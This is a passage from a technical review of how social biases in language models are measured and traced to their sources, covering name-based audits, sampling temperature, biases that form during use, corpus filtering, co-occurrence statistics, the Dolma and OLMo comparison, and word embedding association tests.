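An and Rudinger also fine-tuned BERT on a question set 16 times larger, in which names of every group and token length appeared equally often. The differences between names largely remained, and they conclude that the name biases come primarily from pretraining. The result supports this conclusion, but balanced fine-tuning may simply be too weak to remove the biases, whatever their source. They leave open whether balancing the pretraining text in the same way would reduce the differences.

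An auditor can check whether an effect comes from the names or from the group by signalling the group in another way. In Bowen and colleagues' mortgage audit, the racial gap in approvals was much smaller with names than with explicit labels. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared such signals using 14.8 million prompts. Three models gave advice about health, salaries and legal rights to users whose race was indicated by a first name, an earlier conversation, African American Vernacular English or a label such as "Black male".

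For each question, Tonneau and colleagues measured how far a signal shifted the model's answer from the one it gave without any signal. They then correlated these shifts across questions. Names from different lists produced almost identical shifts, with an average correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.84 between names and explicit labels, but only 0.49 between dialect and the other signals. When the researchers used the same kind of signal for both groups, the shifts for Black and White users correlated at 0.98. The kind of signal therefore mattered more than the group, although some of the similarity between groups may come from wording that their prompts shared, such as the phrase that introduced the name.

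Dialect and racial labels often produced an average gap between Black and White users, while names and earlier conversations produced little or none. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some signals suggested an advantage for Black users and others an advantage for White users. An audit that uses only names may therefore miss a bias that dialect would reveal. Writers may also associate different things with a name, a dialect and a racial label, so an explanation based on training text has to be more specific than "the model learned to disfavour Black people".

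### Chance in the model's answers

Suppose a model draws its answers at random and approves a particular application with probability 0.9, whatever the applicant's name. Two runs will then disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. An auditor who changes the name between the runs will see 18 percent of such decisions flip, even though the name has no effect. *Before a Human Reads the Name* therefore also repeated identical prompts and used the variation between the answers as a baseline. A change of name has an effect if it flips more decisions than repetition does, or if the flips mostly favour one group.

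More runs reduce the uncertainty about any one prompt. If the true approval rate is p, the standard error of the rate observed over n runs is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

If the true rate of a decision is 50%, the standard error of the measured rate is about 11 percentage points after 20 runs and 2.5 points after 400. A gap based on 20 runs of one job posting is therefore weak evidence.

Setting the temperature to zero removes almost all of this variation, but it can exaggerate or hide a difference in the model's probabilities. When a model chooses between two answers, a temperature of T changes an original probability p to

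p′ = p^(1/T) / [ p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T) ]

The sampling temperature can enlarge or hide a gap between names. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 for one name and 0.45 for another at a temperature of 1, the gap is 10 points. It grows to about 20 points at 0.5 and approaches 100 near zero, where the model almost always gives the likelier answer. If the probabilities at a temperature of 1 are 0.95 and 0.80, the 15-point gap disappears at zero because the model says "yes" to both names. Auditors who can read the probabilities directly avoid this problem.

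Rozado used a random temperature between 0 and 1 for each résumé pair and found no significant relationship between temperature and the share of women chosen. However, the correlation was −0.37, which is large enough to leave some doubt. These checks cover only chance in a finished model's answers, and checking for chance in training requires retraining the model.

### Biases formed during use

Most audits start a new conversation for every application. A hiring system with a memory may instead have a record of how its earlier recommendations turned out, and it can form a bias from that record. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, using invented groups about which the models should have learned nothing in training.

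In one experiment, a model acts as a hiring consultant in the fictional Toma City, whose residents come from four villages called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, it receives one job opening and one applicant from each village, with no other information about the applicants. It recommends one of them, is told whether that person suited the job, and earns a point if so. The 20 possible jobs fall into four categories based on the warmth and competence people associate with them. Doctors rank high on both, lawyers on competence, childcare aides on warmth, and janitors on neither. Every applicant has the same 90 percent chance of success in every job, so there is no reason to prefer any village for any kind of work.

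Wu and colleagues measured how far each village ended up in its own kind of job. In a single run, their stratification index is

SI = 2 − average over villages of H, where H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the share of a village's hires that went to job category j. The entropy H is 2 if a village's hires are spread evenly over the four categories and 0 if they are all in one. The index therefore runs from 0, for no separation, to 2, for complete separation. If every village had 85 percent of its hires in one category and 15 percent in another, the index would be 1.39.

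That was the average for the frontier models. Human players averaged 0.84 in an experiment reported by Bai, Griffiths and Fiske in *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, in which 200 people played this version of the game. Random assignment gave 0.25. It scores above zero because each village gets only about ten jobs, which rarely divide evenly.

The explanation is that the player stops exploring too early. Suppose the first Tufa doctor succeeds, as nine in ten would. The model then recommends Tufa applicants for similar jobs, and most of them succeed too, so it gets no evidence that the Reku would have done equally well. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths had earlier proposed this account for people in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*. They found that a rewarding first experience, even an arbitrary one, can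 discourage people from trying alternatives that are just as good or better. Bad luck can have the same effect. According to Tech Brew, after feedback that one of its hires had failed as a doctor, a model avoided hiring that group as doctors and gave its members jobs as janitors.

To find out whether the models had brought these patterns from training, Wu and colleagues compared separate runs of the game. If P and Q are the distributions of one village's hires over the job categories in two runs, and M is the average of P and Q, the distance between the runs is

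D = √( H(M) − [H(P) + H(Q)] / 2 )

The distance is zero if the Tufa get the same mix of jobs in both runs, and it grows as the mixes diverge. The across-run index is the average of this distance over villages and pairs of runs. A model with a fixed belief about the Tufa would keep sending them to the same jobs, so its index would be low, but the models averaged 0.52, compared with 0.47 for people. A model might make the Tufa lawyers in one run and janitors in the next, depending on the first few results.

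Wu and colleagues also ran the game with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants in place of the villages, using jobs stereotypically associated with each group. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash separated the groups to a similar degree, with stratification between 1.21 and 1.52, so the stratification index alone could not distinguish the results for ethnic groups from those for villages. But the across-run index was only 0.14 to 0.30, meaning that the models gave each group much the same jobs in every run, as one would expect if they had learned the associations beforehand.

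The result for invented groups is less clear in one model. When Claude Sonnet 4 answered without writing out its reasoning, its across-run index was 0.30, as low as one of the results with real ethnic labels. This stable pattern may not come from associations with the groups. The published prompt lists the villages in the same order in every round, so a model that favours the first-listed applicant could also produce similar runs. Shuffling the order would test this.

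Wu and colleagues also looked for initial associations by giving each model one vacancy at a time, with no history, and pooling 400 answers. Stratification ranged from 0.026 to 0.234, which they describe as well below the random baseline of 0.25. But that baseline suits a run of 40 hires, and chance produces less unevenness as hires accumulate. With 400 hires shared equally among the villages, random assignment would score about 0.02. The higher scores, such as Claude Sonnet 4's 0.234, may reflect weak initial leanings or very unequal numbers of hires from each village. Weak leanings might help explain the patterns that are stable across runs, but not those that change.

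Guo and Xu (2026), in *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced*, found a similar contrast in a simulated workplace where several models interacted as agents. When the agents were named only by number, strong links between particular agents and jobs developed within a run but almost vanished in the average over all runs. These links are closer to personal reputations than to beliefs about groups, because they concern individual agents. Stereotyped links remained in the average when the agents had profiles with age, gender and appearance. Neuroscience News' *AI’s Spontaneously Develop Social Norms Like Humans* describes another experiment in which biases arose from interaction between agents and did not depend on how individual agents behaved.

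Wu and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the separation. They tested the extra applicant details in a version of the game about placing refugees in Canadian cities.

| Change | Effect on stratification |
|---|---|
| Cut every applicant's chance of success from 90 to 10 percent | Lower in general, but below the random level in only two combinations of model and prompt |
| Set each job's chance of success to GPT-4o's own estimate, from 6 to 87 percent | GPT-4o scored 0.82, or 0.60 when it reasoned in writing |
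| Add applicants' age and education | Average fall of 0.70 |
| Add hair colour and tattoo shape | Average fall of 0.42 |
| Ask for fairness, or describe fairness or diversity as a value | Sometimes lower, but much less so than with a bonus |
| Pay a bonus for variety in hiring | Below the random level for almost all models; Gemini remained biased |

The bonus was one point for the first person hired from a village for a given category of job, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third, and so on. This worked best, but the bonus directly rewards the even distribution that the index measures, so its success shows mainly that models follow incentives. The lower success rate is better evidence that too little exploration caused the separation. Failing more often gave the models more reason to try other villages, and separation fell without any reward for variety.

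The results for age and education also help test another possible cause, missing information. Most models relied less on ethnic group when they had relevant facts about each applicant. Even irrelevant details reduced this reliance somewhat, perhaps because the model could then link success or failure to something other than ethnic group.

When groups really do differ in their chances of success, a bonus for variety penalises some correct choices. But the models were also poor at discovering real differences. In one version, each village was best at one category of job, with a 90 percent chance of success, and worst at another, with a 75 percent chance. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the best village for a job 26.3 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and doubling the number of rounds did not help.

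Most audits test the model in a fresh conversation, where it has no earlier results to learn from, so experience during use cannot explain the gaps they find. For the same reason, these audits would miss a bias that a hiring system developed after several months of feedback.

Wu and colleagues conclude that language models can create new biases and do not merely mirror human ones. The evidence supports this well for the content of the biases, since no writer has linked the Tufa with janitorial work. But the tendency to settle on a pattern too early may well come from training. Pretraining rewards a model for continuing the patterns in a text, and a record in which Tufa applicants keep getting and succeeding in one kind of job contains such a pattern. Tech Brew quotes one of the study's coauthors as saying of generalising from limited data, "That's literally a lot of what they're optimized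 for." Newer and more capable models also separated the groups more strongly than older ones. Post-training that rewards quick success could add to the tendency, and tests on finished models cannot separate its effect from that of pretraining. But if the tendency comes from learning to continue patterns of any kind, removing stereotypes about real groups from the training text would probably not eliminate it.

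## Measuring bias in the training text and comparing it with model output

If a model learned a bias in pretraining, its training text should contain a matching pattern. Researchers can look for that pattern when developers publish the corpus, the full collection of text they trained the model on. A corpus differs from the web because developers discard most of the pages they collect and repeat some of the rest. Both choices affect which people appear in the text and how often.

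### How web pages become a corpus

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, an early corpus that Google researchers built from the archive's April 2019 snapshot. The Google researchers started with 1.1 billion English pages and kept 365 million. They removed fragments, placeholder text and every page containing a word from a blocklist originally made to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions.

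Dodge and colleagues used a classifier to estimate each page's dialect. The blocklist had removed 42 percent of the pages in African American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent of those in White-aligned English. Much of the removed text was harmless. In a sample of removed pages, only 31 percent belonged to largely sexual topics, while others covered medicine, law or politics.

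Developers now start with far more text and filter it in more steps. Ettinger and colleagues documented these steps for Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3. The last column of the table gives one possible effect of each step.

| Step | Web documents left | Possible effect on who is represented |
|---|---|---|
| Collect 104 Common Crawl snapshots | 252.6 billion | Groups that publish little online start out rare |
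| Remove spam, adult sites, malformed pages and pages not in English | 38.8 billion | Pages that mix English with another language may disappear |
| Remove exact copies | 12.8 billion | A stereotype in a widely copied article counts once |
| Remove near-copies, keeping the newest | 9.8 billion | Older versions of a page disappear |
| Remove long passages that recur | 9.7 billion | A long equal-opportunity statement from thousands of job advertisements shrinks to a few copies |

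Ettinger and colleagues then sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics and, within each topic, 20 tiers of quality. Their quality classifier had learned from question-and-answer text and chatbot conversations as examples of good writing, and ordinary web pages as examples of bad writing. To choose the mix of topics, they trained many small models on different mixtures and estimated which mixture would do best on benchmarks. The mix they chose greatly raised the share of science, mathematics and software. They also repeated the best text up to seven times and left out the worst.

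Counting each sentence once can mismeasure the bias in the text a model trains on, because developers repeat some pages and drop others. Suppose 100 sentences about engineers come from top-tier pages, 20 of them about women, and another 100 come from bottom-tier pages, 60 of them about women. Counting each sentence once gives 40 percent women. If the developers repeat the top tier seven times and drop the bottom tier, the figure in the training text is 20 percent.

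Filters can raise or lower a group's share of the mentions in training text. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) applied seven filters to samples of Common Crawl and counted mentions of people who could be matched to Wikipedia. Before filtering, women made up 20.6 percent of the mentions of Western people. C4's blocklist removed 4.2 percent of the women's mentions and 2.3 percent of the men's, which would lower women's share to 20.3 percent. A quality filter that favours text resembling pages recommended on Reddit removed 33.1 percent of the women's mentions and 44.6 percent of the men's, which would raise women's share to 23.9 percent. Filtering probably explains little of the imbalance, since men outnumbered women by almost four to one before it. Some of the imbalance comes from the matching, because Wikipedia covers more men.

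The filters that target offensive text also change what the corpus associates with women. For Western women, the occupation the filters removed most often was pornographic actor, which was not among the most common occupations in the unfiltered text.

Quality filters also favour some occupations over others. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) used self-descriptions on 10.3 million websites to test whose pages ten common filters remove. One of them imitates the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3. Discarding the tenth of pages that this filter scored lowest removed 33 percent of home inspectors' pages, while keeping only the tenth it scored highest retained 38 percent of news correspondents' pages. Several filters also gave slightly lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations. A corpus's information about home inspectors may therefore come more from other people's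 writing than from their own.

Dialect is harder to measure than occupation. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched twelve open corpora for African American Language. They found it in 0.12 percent of documents in Dolma, the predecessor of Dolma 3, and in 0.0009 percent of documents in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational pages. Thirteen of 16 automated filters were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with White Americans.

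Three native speakers then checked texts from C4 that the classifier had labelled as African American Language. They found features of the dialect in 45 percent of the texts the classifier rated 50 to 60 percent likely to be in it, but in only 23 percent of those it rated above 90 percent. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The true share of the dialect is probably even lower than the counts suggest. Dodge and colleagues used the same classifier, so some of the 42 percent of "African American English" pages that filtering removed from C4 were probably something else.

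### Co-occurrence and pointwise mutual information

The simplest way to measure an association in a corpus is to count co-occurrences, the sentences or documents in which two words both appear. Raw counts can mislead, because a common word such as "he" appears with almost everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

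PMI(x, y) = ln [ P(x, y) / ( P(x) × P(y) ) ]

P(x, y) is the probability that a sentence contains both words, and P(x) and P(y) are the probabilities that it contains each one. PMI is zero if the words are unrelated, positive if they appear together more often than chance would predict, and negative if less often.

Take an invented corpus of 1,000,000 sentences. "Nurse" appears in 1,000 of them, "she" in 100,000 and "he" in 200,000. "Nurse" and "she" share 240 sentences, and "nurse" and "he" share 160. Then

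- PMI(nurse, she) = ln [ 0.00024 / (0.001 × 0.1) ] = ln 2.4 = 0.88
- PMI(nurse, he) = ln [ 0.00016 / (0.001 × 0.2) ] = ln 0.8 = −0.22

The gender bias of "nurse" is the difference, 1.10. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, show that this difference has a simple meaning. The frequency of "nurse" cancels out, leaving

bias = ln [ P(nurse | she) / P(nurse | he) ]

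A bias of 1.10 means that a sentence with "she" is three times as likely to mention a nurse as a sentence with "he", since ln 3 is 1.10. Valentini and colleagues found a bias of 1.32 for "nurse" in English Wikipedia, or a ratio of 3.7, using lists of eight female and eight male words.

They also derive an approximate standard error, which depends mainly on the two smallest counts:

SE ≈ √( 1/240 + 1/160 ) = 0.10

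The 95% confidence interval for the ratio, 1.96 standard errors either way, is about 2.5 to 3.7. This assumes the sentences are independent, but a long article about one nurse contains many sentences with the same pronoun, so the real uncertainty is larger.

PMI and a simple percentage can give different results for the same text. Suppose "surgeon" appears with "she" in 50 sentences and with "he" in 100, and "she" is half as common as "he" in the whole corpus. Women account for a third of the gendered mentions of surgeons, which looks like a strong male bias, but the PMI difference is zero because the pronouns appear with "surgeon" in the same ratio as in the corpus overall. The percentage reflects both how often writers mention men in general and how strongly they link men with particular jobs, and a model could learn either or both of these patterns.

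### Comparing Dolma with the output of OLMo

In a study published at the LREC conference in May 2026, Thaler and colleagues compared the whole Dolma pretraining corpus with the output of OLMo 7B, an earlier Allen Institute for AI model trained on it. They measured percentages rather than PMI.

For each of 220 occupations, the researchers retrieved up to 100,000 documents, split them into sentences and counted the gendered words, including pronouns and nouns such as "husband", in every sentence that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8 percent. For most occupations, the female share was lower in the text than in the American workforce.

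The researchers then had three versions of the model write about people in each occupation: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model after preference optimisation. They generated 50 texts for each combination of occupation, prompt and sampling setting. With 220 occupations, 23 prompts and four settings, that made 1,012,000 texts per version, or just over three million in all. They classed a text as male or female only if all its gendered words were of one gender, and discarded the rest.

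Three measures link the text to the output. Let Tₒ be women's share in the corpus for occupation o, and Gₒ their share in the generated texts. The first measure, stereotypical association, is the average distance from an even split. With only two genders, it reduces to

STA = average over occupations of |share of women − 0.5|

It runs from 0, where every occupation is evenly divided, to 0.5, where every occupation belongs entirely to one gender. The second measure is amplification:

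A = average over occupations of (Gₒ − Tₒ)

The third is Pearson's correlation, which is 1 if the output is an exact rising straight-line function of the text and 0 if there is no linear relationship:

r = Σ(Tₒ − T̄)(Gₒ − Ḡ) / √[ Σ(Tₒ − T̄)² × Σ(Gₒ − Ḡ)² ]

T̄ and Ḡ are the averages over all occupations.

| Result | Dolma | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
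| Stereotypical association | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Change in women's share from the text, in points | – | −8.52 | +10.53 | +27.12 |
| The same for architecture and engineering | – | −7.06 | +20.70 | +50.87 |
| The same for installation and repair | – | −14.10 | −3.35 | +7.13 |
| The same for cleaning | – | +2.69 | +11.17 | +29.33 |
| Correlation with the text | – | Strong | Moderate to low | Moderate to low |

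The base model's output resembled its training text, but with even fewer women. Post-training reversed this skew, and the final model over-represented women in most occupations. The stereotypical association metric does not show the reversal because it does not account for direction. It is 0.25 for both the corpus, which leans towards men, and the final model, which leans towards women.

Amplification has the opposite weakness, because it shows the direction of a change but not the distance from an even split. A positive value therefore does not always mean a stronger bias. If women's share of an occupation rises from 30 percent in the text to 57 percent in the output, amplification is +27 points. The formula from *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* gives |57 − 50| − |30 − 50| = −13, a reduction in bias. The base model's negative amplification value means that women's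 under-representation grew.

Post-training preserved part of the occupational ordering. Construction and repair jobs remained the most male, and care and cleaning jobs among the most female. But the share of women in engineering rose from about 19 percent in the text to about 70 percent in the final model's output, overtaking the share in food preparation, which rose from about 33 to 58 percent. Such changes explain why the correlation with the pretraining text fell.

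The post-training data do not simply explain the reversal. In the fine-tuning examples, 39 percent of the gendered associations with occupations were female, so copying them would make the output more balanced but still mostly male. In the preference data, both the accepted and the rejected answers used more male words than female ones, but the imbalance was larger in the rejected answers. Thaler and colleagues suggest that training the model away from the rejected answers increased the number of women in its output. This is plausible, since preference optimisation depends on the difference between accepted and rejected answers, but they did not test it by retraining.

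### How much of the amplification is real

Part of the base model's amplification may come from the way the researchers counted. They counted individual words in the corpus, but they classified each generated text as a whole and discarded texts that contained both male and female words. Discarding mixed texts exaggerates any majority. Suppose every text contains three gendered words, each independently female with probability 0.3. Then 0.3³ = 2.7 percent of texts are entirely female and 0.7³ = 34.3 percent are entirely male. Once the mixed texts are discarded, women's share is 2.7 / (2.7 + 34.3), or about 7 percent, although 30 percent of the words are female. In real passages, most gendered words refer to the same person, so the distortion is smaller. But it could account for some of the 8.52 points, and it would also exaggerate the final model's preference for women. The researchers could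 measure the distortion by classifying passages from the corpus by the same rule.

The versions also received different prompts. The base model completed statements such as "The plumber enjoys" because it could not answer requests coherently, whereas the other two followed requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a plumber". Within each version, changing the prompt type or sampling settings had little effect, but that doesn't show how much the switch from statements to requests contributed to the difference between versions.

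Gadhia and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the base version of Olmo 3, a newer model from the same developer. In its stories, women made up a larger share of nearly all of 84 occupations than American labour statistics show. This could be because the newer corpus contains more women, or because the developers added instruction data during base-model training. The two studies also measured gender differently. Gadhia and colleagues had another language model judge the gender of the person in each story, partly because 15.9 percent of the stories they used to check this method were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns. Thaler and colleagues' word count would miss many such stories. The finding that a model under-represents women more than its training text does therefore comes from one model, and may not be a general effect of pretraining.

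Amplification could also build up when developers train models on other models' output. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) tracked the gap between the probabilities a model gave to men's and women's biographies over repeated rounds of training on synthetic text. The gap against women grew from 0.42 to 0.49 on a logarithmic scale for chiropractors, while a much smaller gap for architects almost disappeared.

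### From correlation to cause

A strong correlation across 220 occupations is unlikely to be due to chance, but the model may have learned from something other than the gendered words near job titles that the researchers counted.

Such counts ignore meaning. "The nurse told him to sit down" links "nurse" with "him", although the man is the patient. Thaler and colleagues' list of occupations includes "model", "conductor" and "principal", which all have other common meanings. For these reasons, Lucy and colleagues replaced simple word matching with a classifier trained to find statements in which people describe themselves. Random errors of this kind would usually weaken a correlation, so they are not a good reason to doubt a strong one, but they can bias the figure for a single occupation. If most sentences containing "model" concern cars or statistics, the count reveals little about fashion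 models.

Dodge and colleagues encountered a similar problem with ethnicity. They asked a question-answering model 294,000 questions such as which of two women, one Arab and one Jewish, was a bad driver. The model, pretrained on C4 and then fine-tuned, tended to associate Jewish people with positive answers and Arab people with negative ones. In C4, 73.2 percent of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7 percent for "Arab". The difference fits the model's answers, but a paragraph mentioning "Arab" can contain many negative words without expressing prejudice, as in a report about the bombing of an Arab city. The gap was smaller in *New York Times* articles and absent in those from Al Jazeera. Dodge and colleagues describe their result as corroborating evidence and say they have not shown a causal link.

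Writers also tend to mention what is unusual. Few people write "female nurse", because readers already expect a nurse to be a woman, but "male nurse" is a familiar phrase. Thaler and colleagues' list of male words includes "male", so each "male nurse" counts as evidence that nurses are men, even though the writer added the word because most are not. A model could learn from the phrase that nurses are expected to be women, and write "she" when no gender is specified. Its output would then differ from the count even though it had learned from the same sentences. It is unknown how often this happens in Dolma.

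Bias in the text and bias in the output can also correlate because both reflect a third factor. In Valentini and colleagues' Wikipedia data, an occupation's gender bias correlated at 0.69 with women's share of the job in the United States. If the gendered words near job titles and the model's output each correlated at 0.7 with the real workforce and had no other connection, they would still correlate with each other at about 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The model could have learned who does which work from employment statistics, first names or descriptions of workplaces elsewhere in the corpus. In that case, balancing the pronouns near job titles might change its output little.

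A correlation this strong is still useful because researchers can use it to choose a specific feature of the text to edit in a retraining experiment. With no correlation, an explanation based on these word counts would have been much less plausible for the base model.

Thaler and colleagues measured representation, or how often women appear in generated text, and did not have the models choose between applicants. A model can write most of its fictional carpenters as men and still choose the woman when a man and a woman with matched qualifications apply for a carpentry job. In Rozado's hiring audit, the models favoured women even in male-dominated professions.

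## Reading associations out of text with word embeddings

Counting the pronouns near a job title captures only some of what a text associates with that job. Sentences about nurses also mention wards, patients and caring, and some of those words appear more often near words for women elsewhere in the corpus. A word embedding uses all of a word's surroundings to represent it as a list of numbers, called a vector. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Large language models have replaced embeddings in most products, but much of the early evidence that software can learn stereotypes from ordinary text came from them. Embeddings are also small enough for researchers to retrain hundreds of times.

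### How contexts become vectors

Word2vec, a widely used method, learns by predicting missing words. *Speciesism in everyday language* gives the example of removing "knife" from "please put the knife on the table" and having the program predict it from the surrounding words. Each prediction adjusts the vectors slightly. "Cup" fits many of the same gaps, so its vector moves closer to that of "knife" even if the two words never appear in the same sentence.

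GloVe, another common method, starts from counts. It records how often each pair of words occurs close together, then chooses vectors that make this sum as small as possible:

J = Σᵢⱼ f(Xᵢⱼ) × (wᵢ · uⱼ + bᵢ + cⱼ − ln Xᵢⱼ)²

Xᵢⱼ is the count for words i and j, wᵢ is the vector of word i, and uⱼ is a second vector that represents word j when part of the context. The dot product wᵢ · uⱼ multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results. Each word also has two constants, b and c, and the weight f makes common pairs matter more.

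Take again the invented corpus in which "nurse" shares 240 sentences with "she" and 160 with "he", while "he" is twice as common overall. If the vectors fit the counts well and the constants absorb how common each word is, then

w(nurse) · [u(she) − u(he)] ≈ ln(240/160) + ln 2 = 1.10

This equals the PMI difference for those counts. Unequal contexts therefore produce a vector that leans towards "she", whether the inequality reflects hospital staffing or prejudice.

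Researchers usually compare two vectors by their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Phrases such as "male nurse" distort simple counts, but using many contexts can partly correct for this. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studied an embedding in which "nurse" was closer to female words than to male ones.

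### Gendered analogies

Word2vec produced that embedding from a collection of Google News articles, giving each word a vector of 300 numbers. Subtracting "woman" from "man" gives roughly the same vector as subtracting "queen" from "king", so a program can complete "man is to king as woman is to" with "queen" by arithmetic. The same arithmetic completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

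A few striking examples could be accidents, so Bolukbasi and colleagues also used a program to generate analogies. It searched for pairs of related words whose vectors differed in nearly the same direction as those for "she" and "he". Ten American crowd workers judged each of 150 pairs. At least five of the ten considered 29 pairs stereotyped, such as nurse and surgeon, and 72 appropriate, such as queen and king. The program selected the pairs that best fitted the she–he direction, so these figures don't show how common stereotypes are in the whole embedding.

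The results for occupations are better evidence, because the researchers did not select occupations for how gendered their vectors were. An occupation's position between "he" and "she" had a rank correlation of 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female it was. The positions also had a rank correlation of 0.81 with those in a GloVe embedding trained on web pages, so the pattern was not limited to news articles or to one algorithm.

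### The Word Embedding Association Test

In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) introduced a statistical test for such associations. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people sort words and pictures. Most people respond faster when flowers and pleasant words share a response key than when insects and pleasant words do.

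The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) replaces reaction times with cosine similarities. It compares two equal-sized sets of target words, X and Y, with two sets of attribute words, A and B. The association of a single word w is

s(w) = average over A of cos(w, a) − average over B of cos(w, b)

and the test statistic is

S = Σ s(x) over X − Σ s(y) over Y

The effect size divides the difference between the two sets' averages by the standard deviation (SD) across all the target words:

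d = [average of s over X − average of s over Y] / SD of s over X and Y together

This example uses invented vectors of two numbers each. The targets are two names associated with younger people and two associated with older people. The only pleasant word, "joy", has the vector (1, 0), and the only unpleasant word, "agony", has the vector (0, 1).

| Name | Vector | cos with "joy" | cos with "agony" | s |
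|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michelle | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Lisa | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gertrude | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Ethel | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | 0.96 | −0.68 |

The younger names average 0.44 and the older ones −0.44. The standard deviation of the four values is 0.58, so d = 0.88 / 0.58 = 1.52. The test statistic is S = 0.88 − (−0.88) = 1.76.

A permutation test estimates how easily chance could produce such a result. Researchers pool the target words, divide them into two equal sets in every possible way and recalculate S each time. The p-value is the share of divisions that give an S at least as large as the original S. Four names allow six divisions, and only the original division reaches 1.76, so p = 1/6, or about 0.17. Four names are therefore too few to rule out chance. With eight words in each set, there are 12,870 divisions, and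 p can fall below 0.0001.

The effect size measures how cleanly the two sets separate, not how strong the associations are. If every s in the table were a hundred times smaller, d would still be 1.52. It cannot exceed 2, which it approaches as the scores within each set become identical.

Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to a GloVe embedding trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. They found the human pattern in every association they tested, including a preference for flowers over insects and for European American names over African American ones. These are their results for gender:

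| Association | People in the human study | Human effect size | Embedding effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female names with family, male names with career | 38,797 | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Female words with arts, male words with mathematics | 28,108 | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Female words with arts, male words with science | 83 | 1.47 | 1.24 |

The human figures depend on how much people vary, while the embedding figures depend on how much words vary, and Caliskan and colleagues warn that the two have different interpretations. A career figure two and a half times the human one therefore does not mean that the embedding is two and a half times as biased as people.

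The embedding also contained accurate information. The gender associations of 50 occupations correlated at 0.90 with women's share of those jobs in the United States. For 50 names given to both boys and girls, the gender associations correlated at 0.84 with the share of people with each name who were women. The same training process thus picks up both employment patterns and prejudices.

Caliskan and colleagues overstate their result when they write that biases in language can replicate the discrimination in Bertrand and Mullainathan's hiring experiment. Their test shows that some names are closer than others to pleasant words, but it includes no jobs, applications or decisions.

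The choice of algorithm can also affect the result. In *Are We Consistently Biased?*, Lauscher and Glavaš (2019) trained several kinds of embedding on English Wikipedia. The link between gender and career was similar in all three they could test, with effect sizes of 1.75 to 1.83. GloVe also showed clear differences in pleasantness between European American and African American names and between older and younger people's names, but a version of word2vec and a related method called fastText showed neither. However, Caliskan and colleagues repeated all their tests with word2vec vectors trained on Google News and found significant effects each time. The gender results therefore look solid, but a claim that a particular corpus disparages older people needs support from more than one algorithm.

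### A century of text

If embeddings reflect the text they are trained on, text from different periods should produce different associations. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, using a separate embedding for each decade from 1910 to 1990. They scored each occupation by comparing its average distances from female and male words, then checked the scores against census data.

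In a modern Google News embedding, women's share of an occupation accounted for 50 percent of the variation in the scores (a correlation of about 0.71). It accounted for less in the historical embeddings, and for only 12 percent in at least one decade. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the average score moved towards women as more women entered these occupations. Yet in every decade, even occupations with equal numbers of men and women were closer to male words.

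Employment explains only part of the association between jobs and gender. In the Google News embedding, crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each job was accounted for 66 percent of the variation in the jobs' gender scores, while women's actual share of those jobs accounted for 45 percent. Garg and colleagues then subtracted from both the scores and the ratings whatever the employment figures could predict, and the remainders still correlated at 0.81. So when people rate a job as more female than its employment figures predict, the text also tends to associate it more strongly with women than those figures predict. A model trained on such text could learn the stereotype as well as the facts about who does which job.

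Descriptions of ethnic groups changed as well. In 1910, the adjectives most closely associated with Asian surnames included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel", while in 1990 they included "passive", "complacent" and "sensitive". Surveys of Princeton students from 1933 and 1969 provide an independent check on the results for Chinese people. Changes in how many students endorsed each stereotype accounted for 47 percent of the variation in how its association with Chinese people changed in the embeddings. The researchers could not extend the method to Black Americans, who share too many surnames with White Americans.

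These comparisons are consistent with the text causing the associations, but nobody altered the text to see whether the associations would change.

### Removing documents and retraining

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019) did alter it. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, they defined a document's contribution to bias as

Δ = B(w) − B(w̃)

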